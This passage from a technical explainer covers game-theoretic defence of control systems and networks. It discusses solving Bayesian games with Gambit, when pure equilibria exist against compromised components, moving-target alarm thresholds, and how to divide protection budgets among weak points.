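Both teams solved their games with version 16.0.1 of Gambit instead of writing their own general solvers. Gambit has changed a good deal since then. According to the Gambit Project's *Install* page, version 16.7.0 came out in July 2026 and a test release of version 17 followed in September.

The Gambit Project's *Equilibrium computation* page lists eleven methods, of which only one, enumpure, searches specifically for pure equilibria. Three of the others work only for two-player games. One of these three solves constant-sum games by linear programming, which maximizes a quantity subject to linear constraints. A modeller who makes every component a player therefore cannot use some of the methods available for a game between one defender and one attacker.

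The Gambit Project's Python function *pygambit.nash.enumpure_solve* returns all the pure equilibria of a game. If there are none, it returns an empty list, and the user must use a method that finds mixed equilibria. In version 17, the function can also report each equilibrium as it finds it, so a controller short of time could act on the first one while the search continues.

Since version 16.5.0, released in January 2026, a separate function has handled the weaker test that considers one decision at a time. The command-line program has a switch for that test, according to the Gambit Project's *gambit-enumpure* page. The ordinary function is safer for the games that Zhang and colleagues build, because it remains correct if someone later lets a component act twice.

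The January release also removed an option for finding subgame-perfect equilibria. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single node and doesn't cut through any information set. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if its strategies also form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In the network, if N2 and N4 are certainly healthy, N1 uses N2 and the packet never reaches N3. An ordinary equilibrium may therefore have N3 planning to use N6, even though N4 would be quicker. Backward induction would eliminate that plan. The difference matters if the defender has wrongly ruled out an attack on N2, because the packet may then reach N3.

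The Gambit Project plans a more flexible replacement for the option. Meanwhile, version 16.6.0 added a fast way to find where each subgame begins. A programmer can use this to solve the subgames one by one, starting with the last.

Gambit also accepts Bayesian games in a compact form called a Bayesian action-graph game, which Jiang and Leyton-Brown introduced in 2010. The file records which actions affect which payoffs instead of listing a payoff for every combination of actions. Version 17 converts such a game to the agent form and returns its pure equilibria. But the Gambit Project's *The Bayesian action graph game (.bagg) format* explains that the file format assumes the players' types are independent. A defender who thinks two servers share a weakness would have to write out the game tree instead, with one move by Nature that draws both types jointly.

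### How long it takes

Zhang and colleagues measured how long Gambit took to solve games for the Secure Water Treatment testbed as they increased the number of components:

| Components | Seconds | Increase over the previous game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | |
| 6 | 3.57 | 4.8 times |
| 7 | 15.85 | 4.4 times |
| 8 | 99.33 | 6.3 times |

On average, each extra component multiplied the time by about five. If that continued, ten components would take about 43 minutes and twelve would take more than 18 hours. Four measurements are too few to extrapolate from with confidence, but the structure of the game gives good reason to expect exponential growth.

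The tree grows exponentially, since a component with two actions doubles the number of paths and a move by Nature can double it again. The number of pure strategies may grow much faster, because a strategy needs an action for every situation the component can distinguish. The game with a single tank and a suspect pump has only 12 leaves, but the indicator has two pure strategies, the valve has four and the healthy pump has 16, which makes 128 combinations. If the last of eight components could observe seven earlier two-way choices, it would face 128 situations and have 2¹²⁸ pure strategies, too many for any computer to list. A faster machine helps only a little, since one five times as fast would allow about one more component. A shortcut that works on every game is also unlikely, because even deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard.

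Solving the game took most of the time needed to prepare a plan. For the eight-component game, the simulator took 11.53 seconds to calculate the utilities, and working out the order of play and building the tree took a combined 0.06 seconds. A plant under attack may not be able to wait nearly two minutes for a plan, particularly if suspicions about its components change again while the solver is running.

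### Solving a network outward from its destination

Some large games break up into small ones. Li and colleagues use this in an algorithm for routing networks, inspired by dynamic programming, a technique that solves small parts of a problem first and reuses the answers. It starts at the destination and works outward. On the seven-node network, it goes as follows:

1. The algorithm marks N5 as solved, since the packet has arrived.
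2. It looks at the nodes one hop away, which are N2, N4 and N7. When healthy, each passes the packet straight to N5, so the algorithm marks them as solved too.
3. N2 and N4 are suspects, so the shortest route through them may not be the best. The algorithm puts the nodes just behind them, N1 and N3, on a to-do list.
4. It moves to the nodes two hops away. N6 has no suspect ahead of it and simply uses N7, so the algorithm marks it as solved.
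5. N3 can now compare N4 with N6. The algorithm builds a small game in which Nature draws the types of N2 and N4 and N3 chooses a neighbour. Gambit solves it.
6. N1 can now compare N2 with N3, so the algorithm solves one more small game and stops.

When both suspects have a 50% chance of being compromised, N3 chooses N6, because N4 is worth only 5.5 on average. With a common payoff, N1 is then indifferent between N2 and N3. Li and colleagues solved the network for their whole grid of probabilities in less than a minute.

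Steps 4 to 6 must run in this order, but the printed algorithm doesn't guarantee it. It makes a node on the to-do list wait only for neighbours one hop nearer the destination. N3 would then be ready once the algorithm had solved N4, and N1 once it had solved N2, so N1 might have to choose before the value of going through N3 had been calculated. In their written explanation, Li and colleagues make N3 wait for N6 and N1 wait for N3, as the calculation requires. A correct implementation would follow the explanation.

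If 20 nodes each have two onward routes, there are just over a million combinations of choices, but a program that can solve the nodes in order needs only 20 comparisons. The network must have several features to allow this.

The program must be able to order the nodes so that each comes after the nodes it can send to. N1 and N3 are neighbours and both are two hops from N5, so distance alone doesn't decide which to solve first. N3 can be solved first because the packet reaches it from N1, and a healthy node doesn't send a packet straight back. If packets could also start at N3, the route through N1 and N2 would be as short as the one through N6. The choices at N1 and N3 might then depend on each other, so neither could be solved first.

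The best way forward from a node also mustn't depend on how the packet got there. This holds in the network because hops add up and the two compromises are independent. But suppose that N2 and N4 share a flaw, so that whenever N2 is compromised, N4 is too. If N2 sends the packet back, N4 is compromised and the packet should go through N6. N3 would then need one plan for packets that had been to N2, another for packets that hadn't, and a way to tell them apart.

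Finally, each game has to stay small. If the healthy nodes share the payoff equally, N3's game has to include N2's type, because N2's type affects the number of sharers even though N2 isn't on any route from N3. Each additional suspect anywhere in the network would then double the number of cases. With a common payoff, N3's game needs only N4's type.

Zhang and colleagues recommend the algorithm for larger systems, but they apply it only to the routing network. A treatment plant is harder to decompose because its utility depends on the combined settings of many valves and pumps, and some components have to infer the types of others from their behavior. Li and colleagues describe the method as specific to routing, but suggest that it might also suit path planning for several moving agents.

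### Storing the answers in advance

Because solving the game is slow, Zhang and colleagues do it in advance for the treatment plant. They choose a range of compromise probabilities, solve the game for each, and store the results in a library. Each entry lists the components' compromise probabilities and the equilibrium actions. When the plant is running, the predictor estimates the current probabilities. The controller then finds the entry whose probabilities have the smallest sum of squared differences from those estimates and carries out its actions.

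The lookup takes 0.01 seconds and the predictor takes 1.89 seconds, so the plant receives its instructions in about two seconds instead of nearly two minutes. If the stored probabilities form a regular grid, the controller can find the nearest entry by rounding each estimate to the nearest grid value.

The library takes a long time to fill. If two of the eight components are suspects and the grid has steps of 0.05, each suspect has 21 possible values, which makes 441 games. At 99 seconds each, these would take about 12 hours. Covering all 28 possible pairs of suspects would take about two weeks on one machine, which is practical, and the work is easy to divide among several machines. If all eight components could be suspects at once, however, the grid would have almost 38 billion entries. The library therefore works best when the defender can assume that only a few components are suspects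 at a time.

Rounding causes errors near a threshold, where a small difference in probability changes the best action. The resulting loss is often small, because the two actions are worth nearly the same there. In the network, suppose the library has entries for q = 0.3 and q = 0.4. If the estimate is 0.34, the controller uses the entry for 0.3 and N3 chooses N4, which is worth 5.98, compared with 6 for the correct choice.

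A coarser grid or higher stakes can make the mistake serious. Suppose the library for the water tank has entries for p = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. At 0.5, turning the valve on and turning it off are equally good when the water is low, and the solver may have stored "on". If the pump's estimated probability of being compromised is 0.62, the nearest entry is still 0.5. The controller therefore turns the valve on, for an expected utility of 30 − 60 × 0.62 = −7.2, when turning it off would give 0. To avoid this, the controller could take the actions from the two nearest entries and compare their expected utilities at the actual probabilities, which is much quicker than solving the game again. Neighbouring entries may also hold different equilibria of nearly the same game, in which case utility can jump even away from any threshold.

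Thresholds can also make components switch back and forth. Zhang and colleagues found simple patterns in the testbed's solutions and wrote them as rules that could replace the library. When pumps P402 and P501 may be compromised, four of the eight components keep the same setting whatever the probabilities are. The others switch, mostly when a probability is near 0.5. Suppose P501 has a 20% chance of being compromised and the estimate for P402 rises from 49% to 51%. Under these rules, pump P302 turns off, valve MV302 closes, and P501 turns off if it is healthy. If the estimate then drops back to 49%, all three return to their earlier settings. The model has no penalty for switching because each component acts only once, but real pumps and valves wear out. An operator could require the estimate to pass the threshold by some margin before anything switches.

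Another difficulty is that each library entry stores only one action per component. In the game with MV101 and P101, the pump's strategy was to switch on if the valve opened and off if it closed. A single stored action can't represent that strategy, so the pump could no longer respond to what the valve does. Storing the whole strategy would solve the problem but make the entries longer.

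## When does a pure-strategy equilibrium exist, and which one should be played?

A game may have no pure-strategy equilibria, one or dozens. The number depends largely on whether the attacker reacts to the defence and on how much freedom the healthy components have in the model.

### When the attack is fixed

A pure equilibrium always exists if the healthy components share one objective and every compromised component follows a fixed rule, such as dropping all requests. Any joint pure plan for the healthy components that gives the highest expected system utility against the fixed attack is an equilibrium. Because there are finitely many plans, comparing them all will find one.

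This plan is an equilibrium because no healthy component can raise expected utility by changing what it does in one of the situations it may face. Such a change wouldn't affect the other situations, so it would raise the plan's overall average, but no plan has a higher average. Randomizing wouldn't help either, because a random mixture of plans is worth a weighted average of their values, which can't exceed the highest of them.

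The proof still holds if the fixed rule is random, for example if a compromised sensor lies 30% of the time whatever the defender does. It also holds if each healthy component receives a fixed positive percentage of system utility. It can fail if these shares depend on which components are compromised, as they did in the seven-node network with equal shares. In that network, the best plan for the system isn't an equilibrium near N3's threshold.

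A strategic attacker may respond to the defender's best plan against the current attack by switching to a different attack, against which that plan may no longer be the best.

### An indicator that may lie

Consider a tank whose water level is low or high with equal probability. An indicator measures the level and sends the signal LOW or HIGH. A valve receives only the signal and should turn on if the level is low and off if it is high. The system scores 1 if the valve does this and −1 if it does not. A healthy indicator reports the true level, but the indicator is compromised with probability q.

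If a compromised indicator always gives a false signal, the signal is wrong with probability q. Following it has an expected payoff of (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q, and inverting it has an expected payoff of 2q − 1. The valve should follow the signal when q is below 1/2 and invert it when q is above 1/2. Because the attack is fixed, a pure equilibrium exists at every q.

Now suppose a compromised indicator chooses its signal to lower the score. If q is below 1/2, there is a pure-strategy equilibrium in which the valve follows the signal and a compromised indicator sends a false one, because neither gains by changing its strategy alone. The value of this equilibrium is 1 − 2q.

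If q is strictly between 1/2 and 1, no pure equilibrium exists. The valve has four pure rules, and each of them fails:

- If the valve trusts the signal, a compromised indicator lies. The valve would then do better by inverting.
- If the valve inverts the signal, a compromised indicator tells the truth. Every signal is now true, and the valve would do better by trusting it.
- If the valve always turns on or always turns off, it scores 0 on average and the indicator can't affect the result. But the valve could then do better against any pure rule the indicator might use. It would earn 1 by trusting an indicator that tells the truth, 2q − 1 by inverting the signal of one that lies, and 1 − q by trusting the signal if a compromised indicator sends the same one every time.

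A mixed equilibrium still exists. A compromised indicator lies with probability 1/(2q), so the signal is wrong with probability q × 1/(2q) = 1/2. The signal is then uninformative, and every rule is worth 0. The valve must ignore the signal, because a compromised indicator could exploit any tendency to follow or invert it.

At q = 0.8, a compromised indicator lies 62.5% of the time in this equilibrium. The valve's rules compare as follows:

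| Valve's rule | Indicator always lies if compromised | Lies 62.5% of the time | Always tells the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the signal | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Invert the signal | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| Ignore the signal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ignoring the signal guarantees an average payoff of 0. Inverting it may do better against an attacker who always lies, but an attacker who notices the inversion can switch to telling the truth, and the valve will then be wrong every time, whether or not the indicator is compromised.

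The valve can get this guarantee by staying on permanently, and only the attacker needs to randomize. In some other games without a pure equilibrium, such as the one where a defender can inspect only one of two servers, the defender must randomize too.

Zhang and colleagues report that the inverting rule is optimal for their tank when the indicator is certainly compromised, and that this agrees with expert judgement. Under this rule, the valve turns off when the indicator signals LOW and turns on when it signals HIGH. The rule suits the attack they describe in words, in which a compromised indicator always sends the opposite of the truth. However, their game tree lets the indicator choose its signal and gives a compromised one a payoff for doing harm. An attacker with that freedom would stop lying once the valve began to invert. The inverting rule is therefore safe only if the defender has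 good reason to think the attack can't change, for instance because the attacker has swapped two wires and left.

Li, Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about teams of software agents. A fully cooperative team has an optimal deterministic policy, but when one member may secretly be an adversary, only a mixed-strategy equilibrium is guaranteed to exist.

### Malicious users of a shared network

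The same kind of chase occurs in larger systems. A congestion game models users who share resources such as roads, servers or network links. Each user picks resources, and the delay on each resource depends on how many users pick it. Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that such games always have a pure equilibrium. *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (Gairing, 2008) extends the model so that each user can be either selfish or malicious. A selfish user minimizes its own delay, while a malicious one tries to raise the average delay of the selfish users.

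Suppose two users share two identical links, and each user is malicious with probability p and otherwise selfish. They use different links when selfish, and a malicious user goes to the link the other uses when selfish. A selfish user who stays on its link shares it with the other user with probability p, and one who switches ends up sharing a link with probability 1 − p. If p is above 1/2, a selfish user should switch, so this arrangement isn't an equilibrium, and Gairing proves that no other pure arrangement is. The threshold is 1/2 for much the same reason as with the indicator, which is that above 1/2 the best response is the opposite of what would be right with a well-behaved partner.

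With more links, even a small probability of malice can rule out a pure equilibrium. Take four users and three identical links, so that two selfish users must share. Without malice, each of these two has one companion and would still have one after moving, so neither has a reason to move. Now let every user be malicious with a small probability p. The malicious types of the two users who are alone on a link will choose the shared link, where they do the most harm. A selfish user there can expect (1 − p) + 2p = 1 + p companions, against at most 1 on one of the other links, so it moves. This game has no pure equilibrium for any p above zero. In general, when the links are identical and each user picks one, Gairing shows that a pure equilibrium exists only if p is at most 1/2 and there are either two links or a number of links that divides evenly into the number of users.

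Uncertainty alone doesn't rule out a pure equilibrium. Gairing cites earlier work on games in which selfish users don't know how much traffic the others will send. These games always have a pure equilibrium if delays rise in proportion to traffic. Unlike malicious players, none of these users wants to harm the others.

Malicious users can also improve the worst equilibrium. In one of Gairing's examples, three users each choose between a route with two links and a route with three. Without malice, there is an equilibrium in which everyone takes the longer route and the average delay is 5. This is an equilibrium only because a user who switched to the shorter route would also have a delay of 5. A malicious user loads every link, which adds more delay to the longer route than to the shorter one. This breaks the tie, so the selfish users all move to the shorter route. The average delay is then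 2 + 4p, or 2.2 if p is 0.05.

Malicious users do not improve a system that is already in its good equilibrium, with an average delay of 2. Across all the games of this kind that Gairing considers, the worst-case damage grows roughly in proportion to the expected number of malicious users. Without malicious users, the average delay in equilibrium can be up to 2.5 times the best possible. If one malicious user is expected and all users are equally likely to be malicious, Gairing's upper bound is 4 times the best possible.

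### How hard it is to tell

If the links are identical, Gairing's rule immediately shows whether a pure equilibrium exists. If links differ and users have different options, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, which means a proposed equilibrium is quick to check but no known method finds one quickly in all large cases. The problem remains NP-complete even if only one user may be malicious, or if each user has at most four options and no link is open to more than three users.

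Gairing's proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Each true-or-false variable becomes a user who chooses between a "true" link and a "false" link, and each condition becomes a user who needs a link that the variables have left free. If the puzzle has no solution, some user moves onto a link that another user, Ann, was relying on. Ann then has to move to a group of three links, where a possibly malicious user can follow her from one to the next forever. If the puzzle has a solution, Ann keeps her link and everyone settles. Deciding whether the network settles is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle.

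Similar results hold for Bayesian games in general. In a game without hidden types, a computer can quickly search a full table of payoffs for a pure-strategy equilibrium, as *Pure Nash Equilibria* (2011) explains, although the problem becomes NP-complete when a compact description replaces the table. Hidden types make the problem hard even with the full table. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* proves that this is true even with only two players in symmetrical positions and all combinations of types equally likely. In a later version, Conitzer and Sandholm state that the problem is NP-complete.

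In *Complexity of Pure Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, Gottlob, Greco and Mancini confirm that result and show that the problem becomes even harder, PP-hard, when the game is described compactly. PP is a class of problems that includes deciding whether more than half of a very large number of cases have some property. A compact description can stand for a vast number of type combinations, and a player's average payoff depends on all of them. The paper also identifies restricted games where the problem is manageable, in which each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours.

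Approximate pure equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy, can also be hard to find. According to *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011), the problem can be NP-hard even when an exact pure equilibrium is known to exist.

These statements are about the hardest cases. For a particular plant with a few components, a program can still determine whether a pure equilibrium exists by trying every combination. For large systems, it helps to know in advance that one exists.

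### Games that always have one

In a potential game, whenever one player alone changes strategy, that player's payoff changes by the same amount as a single function shared by all players. A set of pure strategies that maximizes this function is an equilibrium, because no player can increase their payoff by changing strategy alone. Congestion games without malicious players are potential games. So are games among healthy components that have a common payoff and face a fixed attack, where the function is expected system utility.

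A game with a strategic attacker is usually not a potential game. Suppose the healthy components act as one player and the attacker's utility is the negative of theirs. A potential then exists only if switching between any two defence plans changes the healthy components' utility by the same amount under every attack. In the indicator example, switching from inverting to trusting changes it by 2 if a compromised indicator tells the truth and by 2 − 4q if it lies, so no potential exists when q is above zero. A potential would exist if each attack reduced the system's utility by an amount that didn't depend on the defence, but then the defender would have no reason to adapt to the attack.

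Supermodular games are another such class. Each player's actions run from low to high, and a player gains more from moving up when the others have moved up. Two companies that share data might play such a game, if each benefits more from tighter security when the other is secure too. If everyone starts at the lowest action, the players can move up step by step until nobody wants to go further. Attackers and defenders instead respond to each other in opposite directions. The more truthful the indicator is, the more the valve gains by trusting it, but the more the valve trusts it, the more a compromised indicator gains by lying. *Supermodular Games and Potential Games* (Brânzei, Mallozzi and Tijs, 2001) studies where the two classes overlap, with two-player zero-sum games as one of its main cases.

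A pure-strategy equilibrium is also guaranteed, under standard conditions, when types vary continuously. Suppose a compromised indicator privately draws a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and lies if the number is below 0.625. This is a pure strategy because the number determines the action, but the valve faces the same behaviour as if the indicator lied at random 62.5% of the time. Most component games have only two types, "healthy" and "compromised", so the guarantee doesn't cover them. A modeller can make the types continuous by adding private numbers, but the randomness then comes from those numbers instead of from the strategy.

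For security problems, a more useful check is whether one attack does the most harm against every defence plan. If so, a strategic attacker has no reason to use any other, and the proof for fixed attacks applies. In the seven-node network, a compromised N4 always does the most harm by sending the packet back. The tank's suspect pump also passes this check if all it can do is close. The indicator that can send a false signal fails it, because a false signal does the most harm if the valve follows the signal but helps the defender most if the valve inverts it.

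### Thirty-one equilibria for one tank

Zhang and colleagues find 31 pure equilibria in their tank game when the indicator has an 80% chance of being compromised, and they plot one of them. The simplified indicator game above has none at the same probability. Such counts differ partly because Zhang and colleagues model a healthy indicator as a player that chooses its own signal, instead of assuming that it signals the true state.

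This change alone creates pure equilibria in the simplified game. Suppose the indicator always sends LOW, whether healthy or compromised, and the valve is always on. The signal carries no information, so the valve gains nothing by responding to it, and because the valve doesn't respond, the indicator gains nothing by making the signal informative. At q = 0.8, the game now has eight pure equilibria. Each type of indicator sends one constant signal, which gives four combinations, and the valve is either always on or always off. All eight equilibria have value 0.

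At q = 0.2, those eight equilibria remain, and there are two better ones. In one, a healthy indicator signals the true state and the valve follows the signal, which gives a value of 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. In the other, a healthy indicator signals the opposite of the true state and the valve inverts the signal, which also gives 0.6. Both values depend on the two components using the same code. If a healthy indicator signals the opposite but the valve follows the signal, a compromised indicator can signal the opposite too, and the valve is always wrong.

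The list can also contain the same behaviour several times. Suppose a pump sees both the signal and the valve's setting, so its strategy covers four situations. If the signal is always LOW and the valve is always on, only one of these occurs. The pump's instructions for the other three can vary, as long as no other component would gain by changing its behaviour. A solver lists each variation as a separate equilibrium.

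A central controller avoids mismatched codes by sending every component its part of the same plan, but it still has to choose which plan to send. If the solver stops at the first equilibrium it finds, the controller may carry out one worth 0 when another is worth 0.6.

### Choosing among them

For small games, it is practical to list all the equilibria and choose the one with the highest system utility. For large games, *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* shows that it is NP-hard to tell whether any equilibrium reaches a given total payoff, or even whether there is more than one equilibrium, and that counting them is harder still. These results hold for two-player games without hidden types.

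Zhang and colleagues suggest several other ways to narrow the choice but test none of them. Two are refinements, or stricter definitions of equilibrium. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, players must act sensibly given their beliefs in every situation, including those that normal play never reaches. Those beliefs must follow the rules of probability wherever the rules apply. In a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, each player's strategy must still be a best response when the others make certain rare mistakes.

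Refinements remove equilibria that depend on instructions a player would do better to ignore. Either refinement rules out the water tank equilibrium in which a healthy pump is instructed to stay closed whatever the valve does, because the pump would do better to open if it detects the valve turning on.

But if the valve and pump act at the same time, "off and closed" survives both refinements, because either component would lower utility by changing its action alone. The equilibria with an uninformative signal also survive. If an indicator that always sends LOW occasionally sends HIGH by mistake, equally often at both water levels, HIGH gives no information about the water level either.

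Leader-follower solutions handle these cases better. In a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, the defender commits to a plan first, and the attacker sees it and responds. The defender scores each plan by its result against the most harmful response and chooses the plan with the best score. With two healthy components and no attacker, this gives "on and open". With the indicator at q = 0.2, it gives an informative code worth 0.6. At q = 0.8, trusting the signal scores −0.6, inverting it scores −1 and ignoring it scores 0, so the valve ignores it. A best pure plan always exists here, even if the game has no pure equilibrium, because the defender is comparing a finite list of scores.

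The method requires one controller to choose for all the healthy components and make them keep to the plan. Zhang and colleagues refer to the "strong" version, which assumes that an attacker with several equally good responses picks the one that is best for the defender. This assumption makes no difference when the attacker's gain exactly equals the defender's loss, but it is otherwise optimistic.

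A pure commitment can also be much worse than a random one. In the two-server game, a defender who commits to inspecting one particular server never catches the attacker. A defender who commits to choosing the server by coin toss catches the attacker half the time, even if the attacker knows about the toss, provided they can't see the result.

### When the defence should keep moving

*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş et al., 2021) works out exactly when a defender should randomize for one kind of system. The system is a plant with an alarm that goes off when sensor readings differ too much from a model's predictions. Lowering the alarm's threshold causes more false alarms, but raising it lets an attacker falsify the readings by more without being noticed. The defender doesn't know the attacker's goal, so the attacker's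 type is that goal, and one possible type is "no attacker".

Any fixed threshold except the most lenient starts a chase. The attacker makes the attack as large as the threshold allows. The defender can then catch it by tightening the threshold one step, or can return to the most lenient setting and save on false alarms. The attacker adjusts in turn. The chase stops only if the defender is content to stay at the most lenient setting, which gives the condition. Let c be the cost factor for false alarms, τₘ the average time between false alarms at the most lenient setting, τₘ₋₁ the time at the next strictest, and D the expected damage from the largest attack that the most lenient setting would miss. An equilibrium with a random threshold exists if and only if

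c/τₘ₋₁ − c/τₘ ≤ D.

The left side is the extra cost of false alarms from tightening the threshold by one step. If this cost is greater than D, the only equilibrium is to always use the most lenient threshold. If it is less than D, every equilibrium is mixed. If it equals D, both pure and mixed equilibria exist. When a mixed equilibrium exists, the defender can compute one by linear programming.

Umsonst and colleagues apply this to a simulated system of four water tanks with six possible thresholds. The strictest threshold causes a false alarm every 10 time steps on average, and the most lenient causes one every million. If the four possible targets are equally likely, the defender never uses the two strictest thresholds and uses the other four, from strictest to most lenient, with probabilities of 25%, 15%, 10% and 50%.

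With these percentages, all four attack sizes do the same damage on average. The most damage an attack can do without setting off the alarm is in the ratio 3:4:5:6 across the four thresholds. An attack of size 3 always escapes detection. An attack of size 6 escapes only under the most lenient threshold, which is in force half the time, so it also does 3 units of damage on average. Attacks of sizes 4 and 5 average 3 as well. The attacker therefore does, on average, half the damage possible if the defender always used the most lenient threshold.

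The probabilities stay the same whether an attack is certain or has a 40% chance. They change when the two tanks where an attack does the most damage become the likely targets. The defender then uses the second-strictest threshold a third of the time, which cuts the average damage to a third of the maximum but causes more false alarms.

Umsonst and colleagues acknowledge that the model favours the defender by assuming that an attacker who sets off the alarm gains nothing. It also assumes that each attack finishes before the threshold next changes. They suggest studying an attacker who first watches the pattern of changes. Such an attacker would benefit here from knowing the threshold currently in force, but not from knowing the percentages, because the defender has already chosen them to limit the damage from the best possible response.

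### Whether anyone can certify it

*Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* calls it "uncomfortable" to require players to randomize among strategies that are equally good for them. Safety engineers also have a practical objection, because a controller that randomizes may pass a test and later act differently in the same situation. A deterministic controller always responds to a given situation in the same way, so a tester can check each situation once and an investigator can reproduce an accident.

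It also takes a long time to confirm from behaviour alone that a controller uses the right probabilities. An inspector would need to watch about 950 draws to check with 95% confidence that a threshold comes up a third of the time, to within three percentage points. At one draw a day, that would take more than two and a half years.

Inspectors can avoid the wait by examining the controller's code and its source of random numbers. If the controller keeps a secure record of its draws, an investigator can replay them. The inspectors still have to approve every action the controller might choose, which is easier for alarm thresholds than for valves. The alarm in the four-tank system sits outside the control loop, so changing its threshold doesn't directly affect how the plant runs. A controller that randomly opened an inlet valve while the outlet pump might be stuck would sometimes cause a flood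 even though it was working as intended, and the operator would have to explain this.

The four-tank example gives an idea of how much worse a deterministic rule would do. Umsonst and colleagues also solve a version in which the defender faces one known attacker who is certain to attack. The probabilities they publish for that attacker imply that the largest undetected attack causes about 1,600 in damage. The random defence has an average loss of about 685, counting both damage and false alarms. The best fixed threshold, if the attacker knows it, has a loss of about 844, which is about 23% higher.

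## How should protection be divided among several weak points?

The games so far begin when an attacker may already control part of the system. A defender can also act earlier, by spending money or staff time to make components harder to take over. An allocation game models that decision. The defender gives each component i an amount of protection xᵢ, and the total cannot exceed a budget C. An attack on component i succeeds with probability pᵢ(xᵢ), which falls as protection rises. A successful attack causes the defender a loss of dᵢ and is worth aᵢ to the attacker. The values aᵢ make up the attacker's type, so a thief who wants customer data and a saboteur who wants to flood a plant are different types. The modeller must also decide how many targets the attacker can hit and whether the attacker sees the allocation before attacking.

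Suppose a defender has a protection budget of 1 to divide between two components, worth 10 and 6 to the defender. An attack on a component with protection x succeeds with probability e^(−x), so an attack on an unprotected component always succeeds. Spending half the budget on one component lowers that probability to 61%, and spending all of it lowers it to 37%, so the second half helps less than the first.

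### An attacker with known aims

Suppose the attacker values each component as the defender does, sees the allocation and picks one target. The attacker will choose the component with the higher expected loss, so the defender minimizes the larger of 10e^(−x₁) and 6e^(−x₂).

With an even split, the attacker chooses component 1, for an expected loss of 6.07. If component 1 gets the whole budget, the attacker chooses component 2, for a loss of 6. In both cases the defender could do better by moving some protection to the component that the attacker prefers. This stops being true only when the expected losses are equal:

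10e^(−x₁) = 6e^(−(1 − x₁))

Taking logarithms gives x₁ = ½ + ½ ln(10/6), which is about 0.755 and leaves 0.245 for component 2. The expected loss is then 4.70 whichever component the attacker chooses.

Component 1 gets about three times as much protection as component 2, although it is worth less than twice as much. The defender spends the first 0.51 of the budget lowering the expected loss at component 1 to 6, which is the loss at component 2 without protection, and then divides the rest evenly between them. With a budget below 0.51, component 2 would get nothing.

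### An attacker with unknown aims

Now suppose the attacker wants only component 1 with probability r, and otherwise wants only component 2. Seeing the allocation makes no difference to such an attacker. The defender's expected loss is

10r·e^(−x₁) + 6(1 − r)·e^(−x₂)

and the best allocation depends on r:

| r | Protection for component 1 | Protection for component 2 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
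| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 2.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 4.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.755 | 0.245 | 4.70 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 4.38 |

Component 1 gets no protection when r is below about 0.18, even though it is the more valuable of the two, and component 2 gets none when r is above about 0.62.

The allocation (0.755, 0.245) makes the two losses equal, so its expected loss is 4.70 at every r. A defender who trusts an estimate of r = 0.1 can reduce the expected loss to 2.99 by leaving component 1 unprotected, but will lose 10 if the attacker wants component 1.

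In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) study a more general attacker, who sees the allocation and picks the component with the highest aᵢpᵢ. The defender knows only a probability distribution over the attacker's values. Bier (2005) summarises the work in a report of the same name and explains that the game has a single equilibrium, which is pure. This result requires that each extra unit of protection reduce pᵢ by no more than the one before, and that the distribution meet some technical conditions.

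In that equilibrium the defender may leave a component unprotected, as in the table. Protecting a component more can even raise the expected loss. Suppose component 1 has protection of 0.5 that the defender can't change, and the attacker cares only about success, not about which component is compromised. If component 2 has protection of 0.6, the attacker attacks component 1 and the expected loss is 6.07. If the defender lowers component 2's protection to 0.4, the attacker switches to it and the expected loss drops to 4.02, so the defender should decline the extra 0.2 even if it is free.

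This can't happen when the attacker values the components as the defender does, because the expected loss is the larger of two numbers and protection can only lower them. A defender who wants to use a low-value component to draw attacks away from a high-value one therefore needs to know something about how the attacker's aims differ from its own.

When each component has a separate owner, an owner who adds protection diverts some attacks to the others, who then add protection too. Bier and colleagues find that separate owners together spend more than a single defender would and end up worse off. The healthy components in the earlier games avoid this escalation if they share one payoff.

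### Many components, and deterrence

Bier also considers what happens as the number of components grows. Suppose there is no fixed budget and each unit of protection costs 1. There are N components, all worth 10, and the defender has no idea which of them the attacker prefers. If all get the same protection x, the expected loss plus the cost of protection is

10e^(−x) + Nx

The best x is about 1.61 with two components, 0.69 with five, and zero with ten or more. Each component needs its own protection, but the attacker will hit only one, so most of the spending is wasted. Bier concludes that protecting a large number of individual components is hopeless unless the defender can identify a few that are much more likely targets.

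One of Bier's examples is a country with a large water system in the capital and many small ones in towns. Each small system is fairly safe because there are so many others to attack. That reasoning fails for an intrusion like the one in Minnesota, which hit many water systems at once.

The defender may do better by making attacks less attractive. Suppose the attacker shares the defender's values of 10 and 6 for the two components, and attacks only if the expected gain is greater than some cost K, such as the risk of arrest. With protection still at 1 per unit, the best spending depends on K as follows:

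- At K = 0.5, deterring the attacker would take 5.48 units. The defender does better to buy 2.71 units and accept an expected loss of 2, for a total of 4.71.
- At K = 1, deterrence takes 4.09 units, which is cheaper than 4.71, so the defender buys it.
- At K = 5, 0.88 units are enough.

Spending therefore rises and then falls as attacks become more costly to the attacker. Bier and colleagues find the same pattern in their model.

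### When protection reveals a weakness

Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studies a defender who knows which sites are weak, facing an attacker who doesn't. Extra protection for a weak site reduces the damage from an attack there, but if the attacker can see the protection, it may reveal the weakness.

Whether the defender should accept this risk depends on how much protection helps at the weak site. Suppose two components are each worth 10, one has a hidden flaw, and the budget is again 1. First, let protection lower an attack's success probability equally at both, from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.3x at the flawed component and from 0.4 to 0.4 − 0.3x at the sound one. If the defender always splits the budget evenly, the attacker has to guess, and the average loss is 4.5. If the defender puts the whole budget on the flawed component, an attacker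 who understands this will still attack it, for a loss of 5, so the defender should split evenly and keep the flaw's location secret.

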